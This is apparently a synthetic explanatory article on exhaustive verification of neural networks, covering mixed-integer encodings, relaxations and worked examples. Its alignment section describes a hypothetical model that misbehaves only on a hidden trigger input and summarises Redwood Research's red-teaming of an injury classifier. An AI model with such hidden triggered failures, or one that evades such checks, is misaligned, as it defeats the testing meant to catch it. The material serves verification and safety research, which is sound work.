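# Exhaustive search for worst-case inputs to trained neural networks

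## What is a worst-case input, and why does testing not find it?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove statements about a trained neural network for every input in a chosen set, not only for the inputs someone has tried. Once trained, a network is a fixed mathematical function, and over a bounded set of inputs it has a worst point, much as a curve has a lowest point over an interval. Verification methods search exhaustively for that point. If the search finishes, it has either found an input on which the network misbehaves or proved that the set contains none, whereas testing can find such an input but can't prove that none exists.

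Researchers have compared their neural network verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the unit of the contest, an instance, as a network, a statement about its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. For example, an instance might consist of a handwritten-digit classifier, an image, a limit on how far the input may differ from that image, and a time limit.

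### The problem as a minimisation

Someone has to choose the set of inputs the search covers, called the input region X, and the condition the output must satisfy for every input in X. Together, the region and the condition make up the specification.

To turn the condition into arithmetic, one computes a single number from the network's output, the margin m(x), which is positive when the condition holds at x and zero or negative when it fails. For a classifier, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, use the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. If that difference stays positive over the whole region, no input in the region gives the rival the higher score. The problem is then:

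minimise m(x) over all x in X.

An input at which m is smallest is a worst-case input. (Li and colleagues count a margin of exactly zero as safe. Counting it as a violation is the stricter convention, and the two differ only on ties.)

Often the user needs only the sign of the minimum, so the problem becomes whether m(x) is positive everywhere in X. An input in X where m(x) is not positive is a counterexample. Tools usually reverse the question. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the general problem as whether any input exists whose output has a stated property. If one does, the problem is satisfiable ("sat"), and otherwise it is unsatisfiable ("unsat"). In the competition's specifications, the stated property describes a counterexample, so "sat" means that a counterexample exists and "unsat" means that the network is proved to have none in X. The minimum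 itself gives more information than the yes/no answer, since a network with a worst margin of 0.5 has much more slack than one with a worst margin of 0.001.

### ReLU networks and activation patterns

Verifiers work best on networks with a simple structure, a stack of layers. In Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), each layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to the result. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), whose graph has two straight pieces joined at zero.

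A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive, and it passes that input on unchanged. It is inactive when its input is zero or negative, and it outputs zero. The activation pattern for a given network input is the list of which neurons are active. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the whole network computes a single linear formula on the part of the region where that pattern occurs. Finding the lowest value of a linear formula over a flat-sided region is routine, so one sure way to find the worst case is to go through the patterns one at a time.

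A network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N activation patterns, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes. For a hundred neurons that is already about 10^30, too many to check one by one. But not every neuron can switch within a given region. If bounds on a neuron's input show that its sign is fixed, the neuron is stable and needs no case split. The search has to consider both cases only for unstable neurons, whose input can take either sign.

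### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, so that the region X is a square. The network has two hidden neurons and one output, the margin:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

m = 2.5 − h1 − h2

Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range from −2 to 2 over the square, so both neurons are unstable and there are four patterns to check. Each expression changes sign along one diagonal of the square, and the two diagonals cut the square into four triangles, one for each pattern.

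| Active neurons | Triangle | Margin there | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | right (x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≥ −x2) | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5, all along x1 = 1 |
| h1 only | top (x2 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ −x1) | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5, at (1, 1) |
| h2 only | bottom (x2 ≤ x1 and x2 ≤ −x1) | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5, at (1, −1) |
| neither | left (x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≤ −x2) | 2.5 | 2.5, everywhere |

In the right-hand triangle, x2 cancels because (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, so the margin is lowest along the whole right edge of the square. At (1, 0.3), for example, h1 is 1.3, h2 is 0.7, and the margin is again 0.5. The four triangles cover the square, so the true minimum is 0.5 and the specification "m is positive on all of X" holds.

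A smaller region can reduce the work. If x1 is limited to values between 0.5 and 1, and x2 to values between −0.4 and 0.4, then both sums stay above zero, both neurons are stable, and the single formula 2.5 − 2·x1 applies to the whole region.

### What an attack shows and what a proof shows

Suppose a tester ignores the patterns and just runs the network. At (0, 0) the margin is 2.5, and at (0.9, 0.2) it is 0.7. Each run gives an upper bound on the minimum, since the lowest value over the square cannot exceed any value found there. A tester who happens to try (1, 0) gets 0.5, which is the true minimum, but cannot tell from the runs alone that no other point gives less.

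Proving a lower limit requires an argument that covers all the points at once, such as going through the four triangles. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a kind of argument that needs less computation. It computes a set that contains every output the network can produce, and perhaps some it cannot, then takes the smallest margin over that set. If that margin is positive, the specification holds.

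An attack is a program that looks for bad inputs by trial and improvement. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts somewhere in the region, computes the gradient (how the margin changes as each input changes), takes a step in the direction that lowers the margin, and moves back into the region if the step has left it. If the constant in the example is 1.5 instead of 2.5, every margin in the table drops by 1, so the worst case is −0.5 and the specification is false. But PGD misses the bad inputs if it starts at (−0.8, 0). Both sums are −0.8 there, so both neurons are inactive, and the margin is 1.5 at that point and at every point close to it. The gradient is therefore zero, so the search never moves and ends with a margin of 1.5.

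In this example, a few random restarts would find a violation, because only the left-hand triangle is flat and small gradient steps from inside any of the other three lead to the edge x1 = 1. Random sampling would also work, because about 14% of the square violates the specification. But if the constant were 1.99, the violating share would fall to about 0.25%, and a hundred random draws would miss it more than three-quarters of the time. For a real network, nobody has a map of the corresponding regions. Li and colleagues describe gradient-based attacks as local and heuristic, and prone to getting stuck far from the true minimum. When such an attack finds nothing, there may be no counterexample, or the search may have started in the wrong place.

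A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove a specification. It is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the specification or finds a counterexample. A method that computes only lower limits can be sound without being complete. If its limit is −0.3, the true minimum may still be positive, so the method has to answer "unknown". Li and colleagues limit the minimum from both sides, using tested values as upper limits and proofs to establish lower limits. The distance between the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit is the optimality gap, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the worst case.

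In the competition's scoring, a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. Ladner and colleagues point out that nobody generally knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers therefore require the tool that claims a violation to supply the input, and they run the network on it. A single run is enough to check a counterexample, but there is no comparably quick check for a claimed proof.

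### Local and whole-domain searches

What a proof covers depends on the region somebody chose. A local search stays close to given inputs. A whole-domain search covers every input the network could accept. Robustness is usually a local property: small changes to this image must not change its label. Bollig also lists properties of the whole domain, for example that the output does not depend on the order of the inputs, or that the network computes the maximum of its inputs. (For an image classifier, full correctness is out of reach as a specification, because nobody can write down mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a dog.)

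For example, Bollig gives a network with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of two numbers exactly, and a second network of the same shape with less tidy weights. The second network outputs 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so on these tests it appears to compute the maximum with small errors. Its hidden neurons receive 0.33·x1 + 0.2·x2, −0.1·x1 + 1.13·x2, and 1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2. For the input (−5, −3), all three values are negative, so every hidden neuron outputs zero and the network returns its final bias of 0.07 instead of the correct answer, −3. The error grows without limit as the two inputs are scaled up together. The claim that the network approximates the maximum may well hold on some region of positive numbers, but it is badly false over the whole domain, and the three tests don't reveal this because they use only positive inputs.

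### Why alignment researchers want the worst case

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and good average behaviour does not guarantee that they will. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post from research at OpenAI guided by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts with a model that performs well in training but behaves unacceptably on some input in use.

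The simplest case in the post is a model that fails at random, at an unknown rate, on inputs drawn from the same source in testing and in use. If every failure rate is equally likely before testing, then after t tests without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next d uses is d/(t + d + 1). After ten thousand tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 50% over the next ten thousand uses and about 99% over the next million. This case is favorable, because inputs in use rarely come from exactly the same source as the tests.

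The post also describes a much harder case, in which a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. No tester can build that input, but it could appear after somebody publishes the factors. Exhaustive search does not make the input easy to find either, because a verifier that returned it would have factored the number. But a sound verifier would never certify the model as safe.

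Christiano and other alignment researchers have considered three techniques for addressing worst-case behaviour. Adversarial training searches for bad inputs and trains the model on them. Interpretability looks inside the model for the mechanism that would produce the bad behaviour. Verification tries to prove that no bad input exists.

In 2022, Redwood Research, an alignment research organisation, made a serious attempt at adversarial training in a project Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used a language model that adds one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury to a character. Letting one through counted as a catastrophic failure. The researchers chose this artificial task because people without special training can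 recognise a failure.

They attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it on what they found. First, contractors wrote deceptive examples by hand. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, then paraphrased those examples in bulk. Finally, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower that score. The three rounds added nearly 19,000 examples to the training data.

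The classifier did become harder to fool. With the tool, a contractor needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. But these figures only measure how long particular people took with particular tools. On ordinary story continuations, the training made no visible difference. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious examples. With so few misses, sampling could hardly have detected an improvement.

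The failures did not go away either. The contractors' later finds tended to be borderline, with the injury only implied, but members of the research team then used the same tool with different tactics to construct more blatant failures, with direct injuries. The borderline finds were therefore not evidence that the worst cases had gone. An attacker's results show only that the classifier's worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure found, and a more skilful attacker may find a worse one.

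The experiment did not establish a lower limit on the classifier's reliability. The researchers placed no restriction on the text an attacker could write, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 twenty-word sequences. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that later work might establish such a limit with semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the network with a simpler optimisation problem whose worst case a solver can compute.

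## How is a trained network written as a mixed-integer program?

Checking the four triangles by hand was an exhaustive search. To do the same search by computer, researchers write the network as a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Manufacturers and transport companies have long used MIPs for planning, so fast general-purpose solvers already exist.

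Most of a ReLU network already fits this format, because each weighted sum is a linear equation. Each ReLU is nonlinear, so it needs one extra variable.

### Encoding one ReLU

Let z be the neuron's input and h its output, and suppose z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Add a variable a that must be either 0 or 1, and require:

h ≥ z

h ≥ 0

h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

h ≤ u·a

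Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) prove in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that these constraints describe the ReLU exactly. The proof has only two cases.

If a = 0, then h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0. Since h ≥ 0, h must be 0. The constraint h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0, which is the inactive case. The remaining constraint becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which always holds because z is never below l.

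If a = 1, then h ≤ z − l(1 − a) becomes h ≤ z. Since h ≥ z as well, h = z. The constraint h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0, which is the active case, and h ≤ u always holds because z is never above u.

The variable a therefore records whether the neuron is active. When z is exactly 0, both values of a give h = 0. This is called a "big-M" encoding, after the large constant M that modellers traditionally use to switch a constraint off. Here −l and u take the place of M.

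### The running example as a program

In the example network, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2. The full program is:

minimise 2.5 − h1 − h2, subject to

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

h1 ≥ z1, h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≤ z1 + 2(1 − a1), h1 ≤ 2·a1

h2 ≥ z2, h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≤ z2 + 2(1 − a2), h2 ≤ 2·a2

a1 and a2 are each 0 or 1

Each setting of a1 and a2 corresponds to one of the four triangles. For example, a1 = 1 and a2 = 0 force h2 = 0 and x1 ≤ x2, which leaves the top triangle. In a deeper network, the h values of one layer are used in the equations for the z values of the next. Each additional neuron adds one binary variable and a few constraints to the program, but can double the number of activation patterns.

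The method works for any network built from piecewise-linear functions, whose graphs consist of flat pieces. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz et al., 2023) lists several such activation functions besides the ReLU, including the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear, so they fit too. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid are not piecewise linear and have to be approximated.

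### Max-pooling, misclassification and distance

Image networks often contain max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values v1, …, vk. Tjeng and colleagues give each value its own binary variable and require these variables to add up to 1, so that the solver has to pick exactly one value as the maximum. The output y must satisfy y ≥ vi for every i, and also

y ≤ vi + (1 − ai)(Ui − li),

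where li is the lowest possible value of vi and Ui is the highest value that any of the others can reach. If ai = 1, this gives y = vi. If ai = 0, the right-hand side is at least Ui, so the constraint excludes nothing. Some values can be dropped beforehand. If v1 never exceeds 1 and v2 never falls below 1.2, v1 can't be the maximum.

For a classifier, the input region usually contains all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some radius r. That takes two linear constraints per pixel, plus limits that keep each pixel between 0 and 1. One can then either minimise the correct label's margin over each rival label in a separate program, or encode the highest rival score as a maximum and use a single program to check whether any input makes it exceed the correct label's score.

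Both versions assume that the correct label is the same throughout the region, which isn't always true. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) applies the method to networks that classify the operating state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. A small change in generation can make a safe grid unsafe, and then the label should change. So for each changed label, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis had to work out whether the grid had crossed the safety boundary or the network had misclassified it.

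To find how far an input must move before its label changes, one instead minimises the distance, with misclassification as a constraint. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel, one adds a variable d that is at least as large as every change in either direction, and minimises d. The sum of the absolute changes can be handled similarly, but straight-line distance makes the objective quadratic and needs a solver that accepts quadratic objectives.

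If the example network's constant is lowered to 1.5 and each input may move by at most d from (0, 0), h1 + h2 can reach 2d, so the margin can fall to 1.5 − 2d. The margin reaches zero at d = 0.75, the smallest distortion that violates the specification.

If the network has a single output, such as a predicted cost or a reward model's score, the solver can maximise or minimise that output directly under the same constraints.

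### How a solver closes the gap

A MIP solver starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement and letting each a take any value from 0 to 1. This leaves a linear program, which is much easier to solve. In the example, setting a1 = a2 = 0.75 at the point (1, 0) allows h1 and h2 to be 1.5 each, although the real network gives 1 for both. The objective is then 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and no other choice gives less. Every real behaviour of the network is still allowed, so the true minimum can't be below −0.5. (Dropping the whole-number requirement in this way gives the triangle relaxation, which the next section covers.)

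The solver also keeps the best feasible solution it has found, called the incumbent. Running the network on the input (1, 0) gives a margin of 0.5, so the true minimum lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the optimality gap is 1.

To narrow the gap, the solver splits the problem on one of the binary variables:

- With a1 = 0, the linear program gives a lower limit of 0.5. Nothing in this half can beat the incumbent, so the solver discards it.
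- With a1 = 1, the lower limit is still −0.5, so the solver splits this half again on a2. Both quarters have a lower limit of 0.5.

The lower limit now equals the incumbent, so the solver has proved that the minimum is 0.5. This took five linear programs, one more than the number of triangles, so the method saves no work on a network this small. On a larger network, discarding a single case can remove millions of activation patterns.

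If someone stops the solver early, everything it has established still holds. After the first linear program in the example, the minimum margin is known to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which doesn't settle the specification. If the constant were 3.5, the same step would put the minimum between 0.5 and 1.5, which would prove the specification even though the gap is still 1. If the constant were 1.5, the point (1, 0) would be a counterexample and the solver could stop.

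Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis minimise the difference between the two outputs, and they treat a positive result as a guarantee only if the optimality gap is zero. They need this condition because the result is the incumbent, and a longer search might find a lower value. If the solver's lower bound is positive, however, the specification holds regardless of the gap.

### Why tight bounds matter

The encoding requires bounds l and u for every neuron before the search begins. Any valid bounds give the right answer if the search finishes, but loose bounds can prevent it from finishing.

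Tight bounds can show that a neuron is stable, in which case h = z or h = 0 replaces its encoding and removes a binary variable. For neurons that remain unstable, tighter bounds make the linear program more accurate, because the highest h the constraints allow with fractional values of a is u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, replacing the bounds −2 and 2 with −10 and 10 lowers the first limit from −0.5 to −8.5, although the true minimum is still 0.5.

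Bounds that are too tight are worse than loose ones, because they exclude values the neurons can actually take. If someone wrongly set u = 0.5 for both neurons, the solver would report an incorrect minimum of 1.5.

The fastest way to find bounds is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each sum from the ranges of its terms. This is exact for the first layer, but in later layers it treats the neurons' values as if they were independent. In the example, h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 2, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin, which would require both to equal 2 at the same input. A more accurate but much slower method solves two linear programs per neuron, one for the lowest possible input and one for the highest.

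Tjeng and colleagues first computed bounds with interval arithmetic, then used linear programs only for neurons whose sign was still in doubt, because tighter bounds can't simplify the encoding of a neuron already known to be stable. They also recomputed the bounds for the small region around each image, where more neurons are stable.

They measured the effect of each choice by removing the choices one at a time on a network with 4,804 ReLUs that classifies handwritten digits. The times are averages per image.

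| Version | Finding bounds | Solving the MIP | Images that hit the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | none |
| Linear programs for every neuron | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | none |
| Bounds computed over all possible images | 1.49 s, plus 3,593 s once | 56.47 s | 0.47% |
| Same size of bound on both sides | 4,465 s | 133 s | 3.00% |

In the last version, a neuron with a range from −0.1 to 5 gets the symmetric bounds −5 and 5. Three of the four earlier MIP verifiers that Tjeng and colleagues discuss used symmetric bounds. Using them instead of separate lower and upper bounds made the whole procedure more than a thousand times slower.

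### From Reluplex to 100,000 neurons

The leading exact method before this was Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a type of program that combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. Reluplex answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether any input in the region has a margin of zero or less. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that can be temporarily inconsistent. For instance, if z1 = 1 and h1 = 1.5, it changes one of the two values to make them consistent. If the same neuron repeatedly needs correction, Reluplex splits the problem into the active and inactive cases. Because it postpones these splits, many neurons never need one.

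Tjeng and colleagues' MIP verifier found the smallest distortion that changes a digit's label between a hundred and a thousand times faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from another group's paper, so the two methods may have run on different machines, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

Their main result concerns MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They tested the network with 4,804 ReLUs, which other researchers had trained to resist small changes, and let every pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The solver found a change that produced a wrong label for 4.38% of the test images and proved that no such change exists for the rest. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% of images that the network got wrong without any change.

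Before this, the error rate was known only to lie between 4.11%, the share of images for which the PGD attack found a wrong label, and 5.82%, the best proven upper limit. The attack's figure was close to the true rate here, but it was much too low for a network of the same design trained for a radius of 0.4, where PGD found errors on 39.22% of images and the true rate was 48.98%.

The search was feasible because few neurons could switch. For the 4,804-ReLU network at radius 0.1, an average of only 121 neurons were unstable around a given image, and the solver didn't need to split for more than 95% of the images. A network with the same layout but trained on adversarial examples had an average of 546 unstable neurons and took almost forty times as long per image. Some images reached the twenty-minute limit, so its error rate is known only to be between 4.21% and 7.21%. The total number of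 neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

The paper's largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10. The solver settled all but 0.31% of the test images, but on average fewer than 2,000 of the network's neurons were unstable. The result shows that an exact search can handle a network of that size if training has left most of its neurons stable. This particular network was of little use as a classifier, though, because it misclassified 73% of the unaltered photographs.

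### Stronger encodings

The big-M encoding is exact when a is a whole number, but it is weaker in the linear programs that the solver uses along the way, which allow a to be a fraction. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, call an encoding ideal if a is a whole number at every corner of the region allowed by the linear program. A linear program always has a best solution at a corner, so with an ideal encoding of a single neuron, there is always a best solution in which a is a whole number.

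Big-M is ideal for a ReLU with one input, but a real neuron's z is a weighted sum of several inputs, and the big-M constraints depend only on that sum. At the point (1, 0) in the example, z1 = 1, and the linear program permits h1 = 1.5 by mixing z1 = 2 (weight 0.75) with z1 = −2 (weight 0.25). But z1 = −2 occurs only at (−1, −1), and no mixture that includes this point can have x1 = 1, because 1 is the largest value x1 can take. Every point with x1 = 1 has z1 ≥ 0, where the neuron outputs z1 unchanged, so h1 should be 1.

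Anderson and colleagues derive the constraints that rule out such mixtures. Take a neuron h = ReLU(w·x + b). For each input i, let Li be the end of its range that makes wi·xi smallest and Ui the end that makes it largest. Then for every subset I of the inputs,

h ≤ Σ(i in I) wi(xi − Li(1 − a)) + (b + Σ(i not in I) wi·Ui)·a.

Choosing all the inputs gives the big-M constraint h ≤ z − l(1 − a), and choosing none gives h ≤ u·a. The new constraints come from the other subsets. In the example, choosing only x2 gives h1 ≤ 1 + x2 for one neuron and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 for the other. Adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. The first linear program now gives the exact answer, so the solver doesn't have to split.

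A neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has 2^784 subsets of inputs, far too many to write down a constraint for each. Anderson and colleagues therefore start with big-M and solve the linear program. They then find the constraint that its solution violates most, add it and solve again. Finding that constraint takes a single pass through the neuron's inputs, because they can decide separately whether each input belongs in the subset.

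They tested this on 100 problems from a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Plain big-M took an average of 1,233 seconds and failed to finish on 79 problems. With the added constraints, the average fell to 174 seconds, and the average remaining gap fell from about 6% to about 0.5%. On a second network, whose training had pushed its weights towards zero, the added constraints cut the average from 435 seconds to 9, and every problem finished within two minutes.

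Another ideal encoding gives each neuron its own copy of its inputs. It is just as tight for a single neuron, but it makes the program much larger, and it took an average of 890 seconds on the first network. Even when the encoding of every neuron is ideal, the encoding of the whole network may not be. The example came out exact at the first step partly because it has only one hidden layer and two neurons.

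In *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022) extend the approach to staircase-shaped activation functions. These occur in quantised networks, which save memory by storing values in only a few bits. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette also point out that relying on mixed-integer programming limits the size of network that exact verifiers can handle.

### Where the method stands in 2026

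The encoding of Tjeng and colleagues is still a standard point of comparison. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite MIPs repeatedly and kept the versions that a commercial solver finished fastest. On 100 hard verification problems with a ten-minute limit each, the standard encoding solved 71 and the best rewritten one solved 86. The average time fell from about 70 seconds to 21. Nine years after the original paper, changing the encoding alone could still make verification much faster.

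This kind of automatic rewriting also carries a risk for verification. Yuan and colleagues check a new encoding by comparing its answers with known correct answers on a set of test problems. An encoding could pass that check and still exclude some real behaviour of another network, so the solver might declare a false specification proved. The big-M encoding and the constraints of Anderson and colleagues have mathematical proofs that this can't happen as long as the bounds are valid. A rewritten encoding would need its own proof before anyone could rely on it to certify a network.

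## How do relaxations bound the worst case, and what do they lose?

A mixed-integer program describes the network exactly, but it can take too long to solve. A relaxation is a simpler problem that is much faster to solve. It allows every real behaviour of the network and also some impossible ones, so its lowest margin can't be higher than the true minimum.

A positive lowest margin therefore proves the specification, but a zero or negative one is inconclusive, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete*. Li and colleagues add that a relaxation does not show how far its bound is from the true minimum, so a bound of −0.5 could come from a real counterexample or from an impossible behaviour that the relaxation allows.

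### Interval propagation

The simplest relaxation is the interval arithmetic of the previous section, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule in terms of the middle and half-width of each range. The middle of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the middles, plus the bias. Its half-width is the sum of the half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero.

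In the running example, h1 and h2 each have middle 1 and half-width 1, so the margin has middle 0.5 and half-width 2. Its lower end is −1.5, as found earlier. No input reaches this value, because h1 and h2 would both have to equal 2. But h1 = 2 only at (1, 1), where h2 is 0, and h2 = 2 only at (1, −1), where h1 is 0. Interval propagation misses this because it lets each neuron take its worst value at a different input, although both neurons always receive the same input.

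### The triangle relaxation

In the previous section, the MIP solver's first step was to solve the triangle relaxation, which keeps the link between a neuron's input z and its output h. Without the binary variables, its constraints on an unstable neuron are:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last constraint keeps h on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). On a graph of h against z, the three constraints enclose a triangle whose two lower edges are the ReLU's graph between l and u. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains this graph (a shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points), so no linear constraints on z and h alone can be tighter.

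In the example, the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + 1 for both neurons. Adding the two lines gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3,

so the margin is at least −0.5, which was the solver's first lower limit. The triangle does better than intervals because z1 and z2 now have to come from the same input, but it also fails to prove a specification that holds.

The upper line is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the difference is −l·u/(u − l), or 1 in the example. At (1, 1), the relaxation gets h1 right but allows h2 to be 1 when it is really 0. At (1, 0), it allows each neuron to be 0.5 too high. The total excess is 1 everywhere on the right edge of the square, which accounts for the whole difference between −0.5 and 0.5. The excess is much smaller for a neuron whose range lies almost entirely on one side of zero. With bounds of −0.1 and 5, for instance, it is never more than about 0.1,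 and for a stable neuron it is zero.

The loss also depends on the size of the region. If each input ranges from −r to r instead of from −1 to 1, the lower bounds are:

| Method | Lowest margin | Proves the specification for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.5 − 4r | r below 0.625 |
| Triangle | 2.5 − 3r | r below about 0.83 |
| Exact search | 2.5 − 2r | r below 1.25 |

All three methods succeed on a small enough region. Between 0.83 and 1.25, the network is safe but neither relaxation can show it.

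### Linear bound propagation

Applying the triangle to every neuron gives a linear program, which is slow to solve for a large network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that needs no solver. It puts one line above each activation function and one line below it, then combines the lines into a single linear bound on the output. (DeepPoly, another well-known method, is mathematically the same.)

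For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The triangle has two lower edges, but CROWN can use only one line, so it takes h ≥ αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. Every such slope gives a valid bound. The method then works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output with one of its lines. To get a lower bound on the margin, use the lower line if the output's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative.
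3. Replace each z with its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain. The signs in step 2 are now those of the collected coefficients, not of the original weights.
5. Find the lowest value of the resulting linear formula over the region. For a box, this means setting each input to whichever end of its range makes its term smallest.

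In the example, both hidden outputs have coefficient −1, so step 2 uses the upper lines:

m ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − z1/2 − z2/2.

Replacing z1 with x1 + x2 and z2 with x1 − x2 gives m ≥ 0.5 − x1. The right side is lowest at x1 = 1, where it is −0.5. This equals the triangle's bound because only the upper lines matter here.

The lines require bounds l and u for every neuron. CROWN finds these with the same backward pass, treating each neuron in turn as the output. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, but Zhang and colleagues still bounded a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also handles smooth activation functions. For positive inputs, for example, the sigmoid bends downwards, so a tangent lies above it and the line joining its end points lies below it.

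### Choosing the slopes

The lower slopes start to matter if the margin is 2.5 + h1 − h2 instead. Its true minimum is 0.5, at (1, −1). The coefficient of h1 is now positive, so the backward pass uses h1 ≥ α·z1 and gives

m ≥ 1.5 + (α − 0.5)x1 + (α + 0.5)x2.

With α = 1, the lowest value is −0.5, which proves nothing. With any α from 0 to 0.5, it is 0.5, which is exact.

The original CROWN picks each slope by a fixed rule that minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is u²/2 for a slope of 0 and l²/2 for a slope of 1, so the rule chooses 1 when u is larger than −l. In the example the two areas are equal, and even when they differ, the rule doesn't depend on how the neuron affects the margin.

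Xu and colleagues instead choose the slopes by optimisation, in a method now usually called α-CROWN. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the procedure. The procedure computes the output bound, calculates how the bound changes with each slope, adjusts the slopes to raise the bound, and moves any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. In the example, starting from α = 1, the bound is 1.5 − 2α, so the procedure lowers α until α reaches 0.5. Each repetition requires a full backward pass, but a user can stop at any time and still have a valid bound.

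With the best slopes, this procedure gives the same answer as the linear program if both use the same l and u for every neuron. It can also do better, because the linear program keeps l and u fixed, while Xu and colleagues adjust the slopes used to compute them at the same time, which can tighten l and u and so lower the upper lines. The calculation resembles ordinary network training, so it runs well on graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, is still built on this method, with case splitting and extra constraints added.

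### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many such methods, and researchers were still making them tighter. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that most of the existing methods relax each activation function separately, so none of them can beat the best relaxation of that kind. For a ReLU network, the best one applies the triangle to every neuron, with the tightest l and u that the triangle relaxation itself can provide. Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier, holds for several methods that start from the dual problem, a standard way to bound a minimum from below by penalizing broken constraints.

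To see whether the barrier mattered in practice, they computed the limit itself. This meant solving separate linear programs for the lower and upper bound of every hidden neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows some results for a small digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as they are or after some change within the radius. The exact solver had an hour per image, and where it ran out of time, only a range is known.

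| Training | Radius | Error on unaltered images | Robust error, exact solver | Upper limit, best triangle relaxation | Upper limit, fast propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
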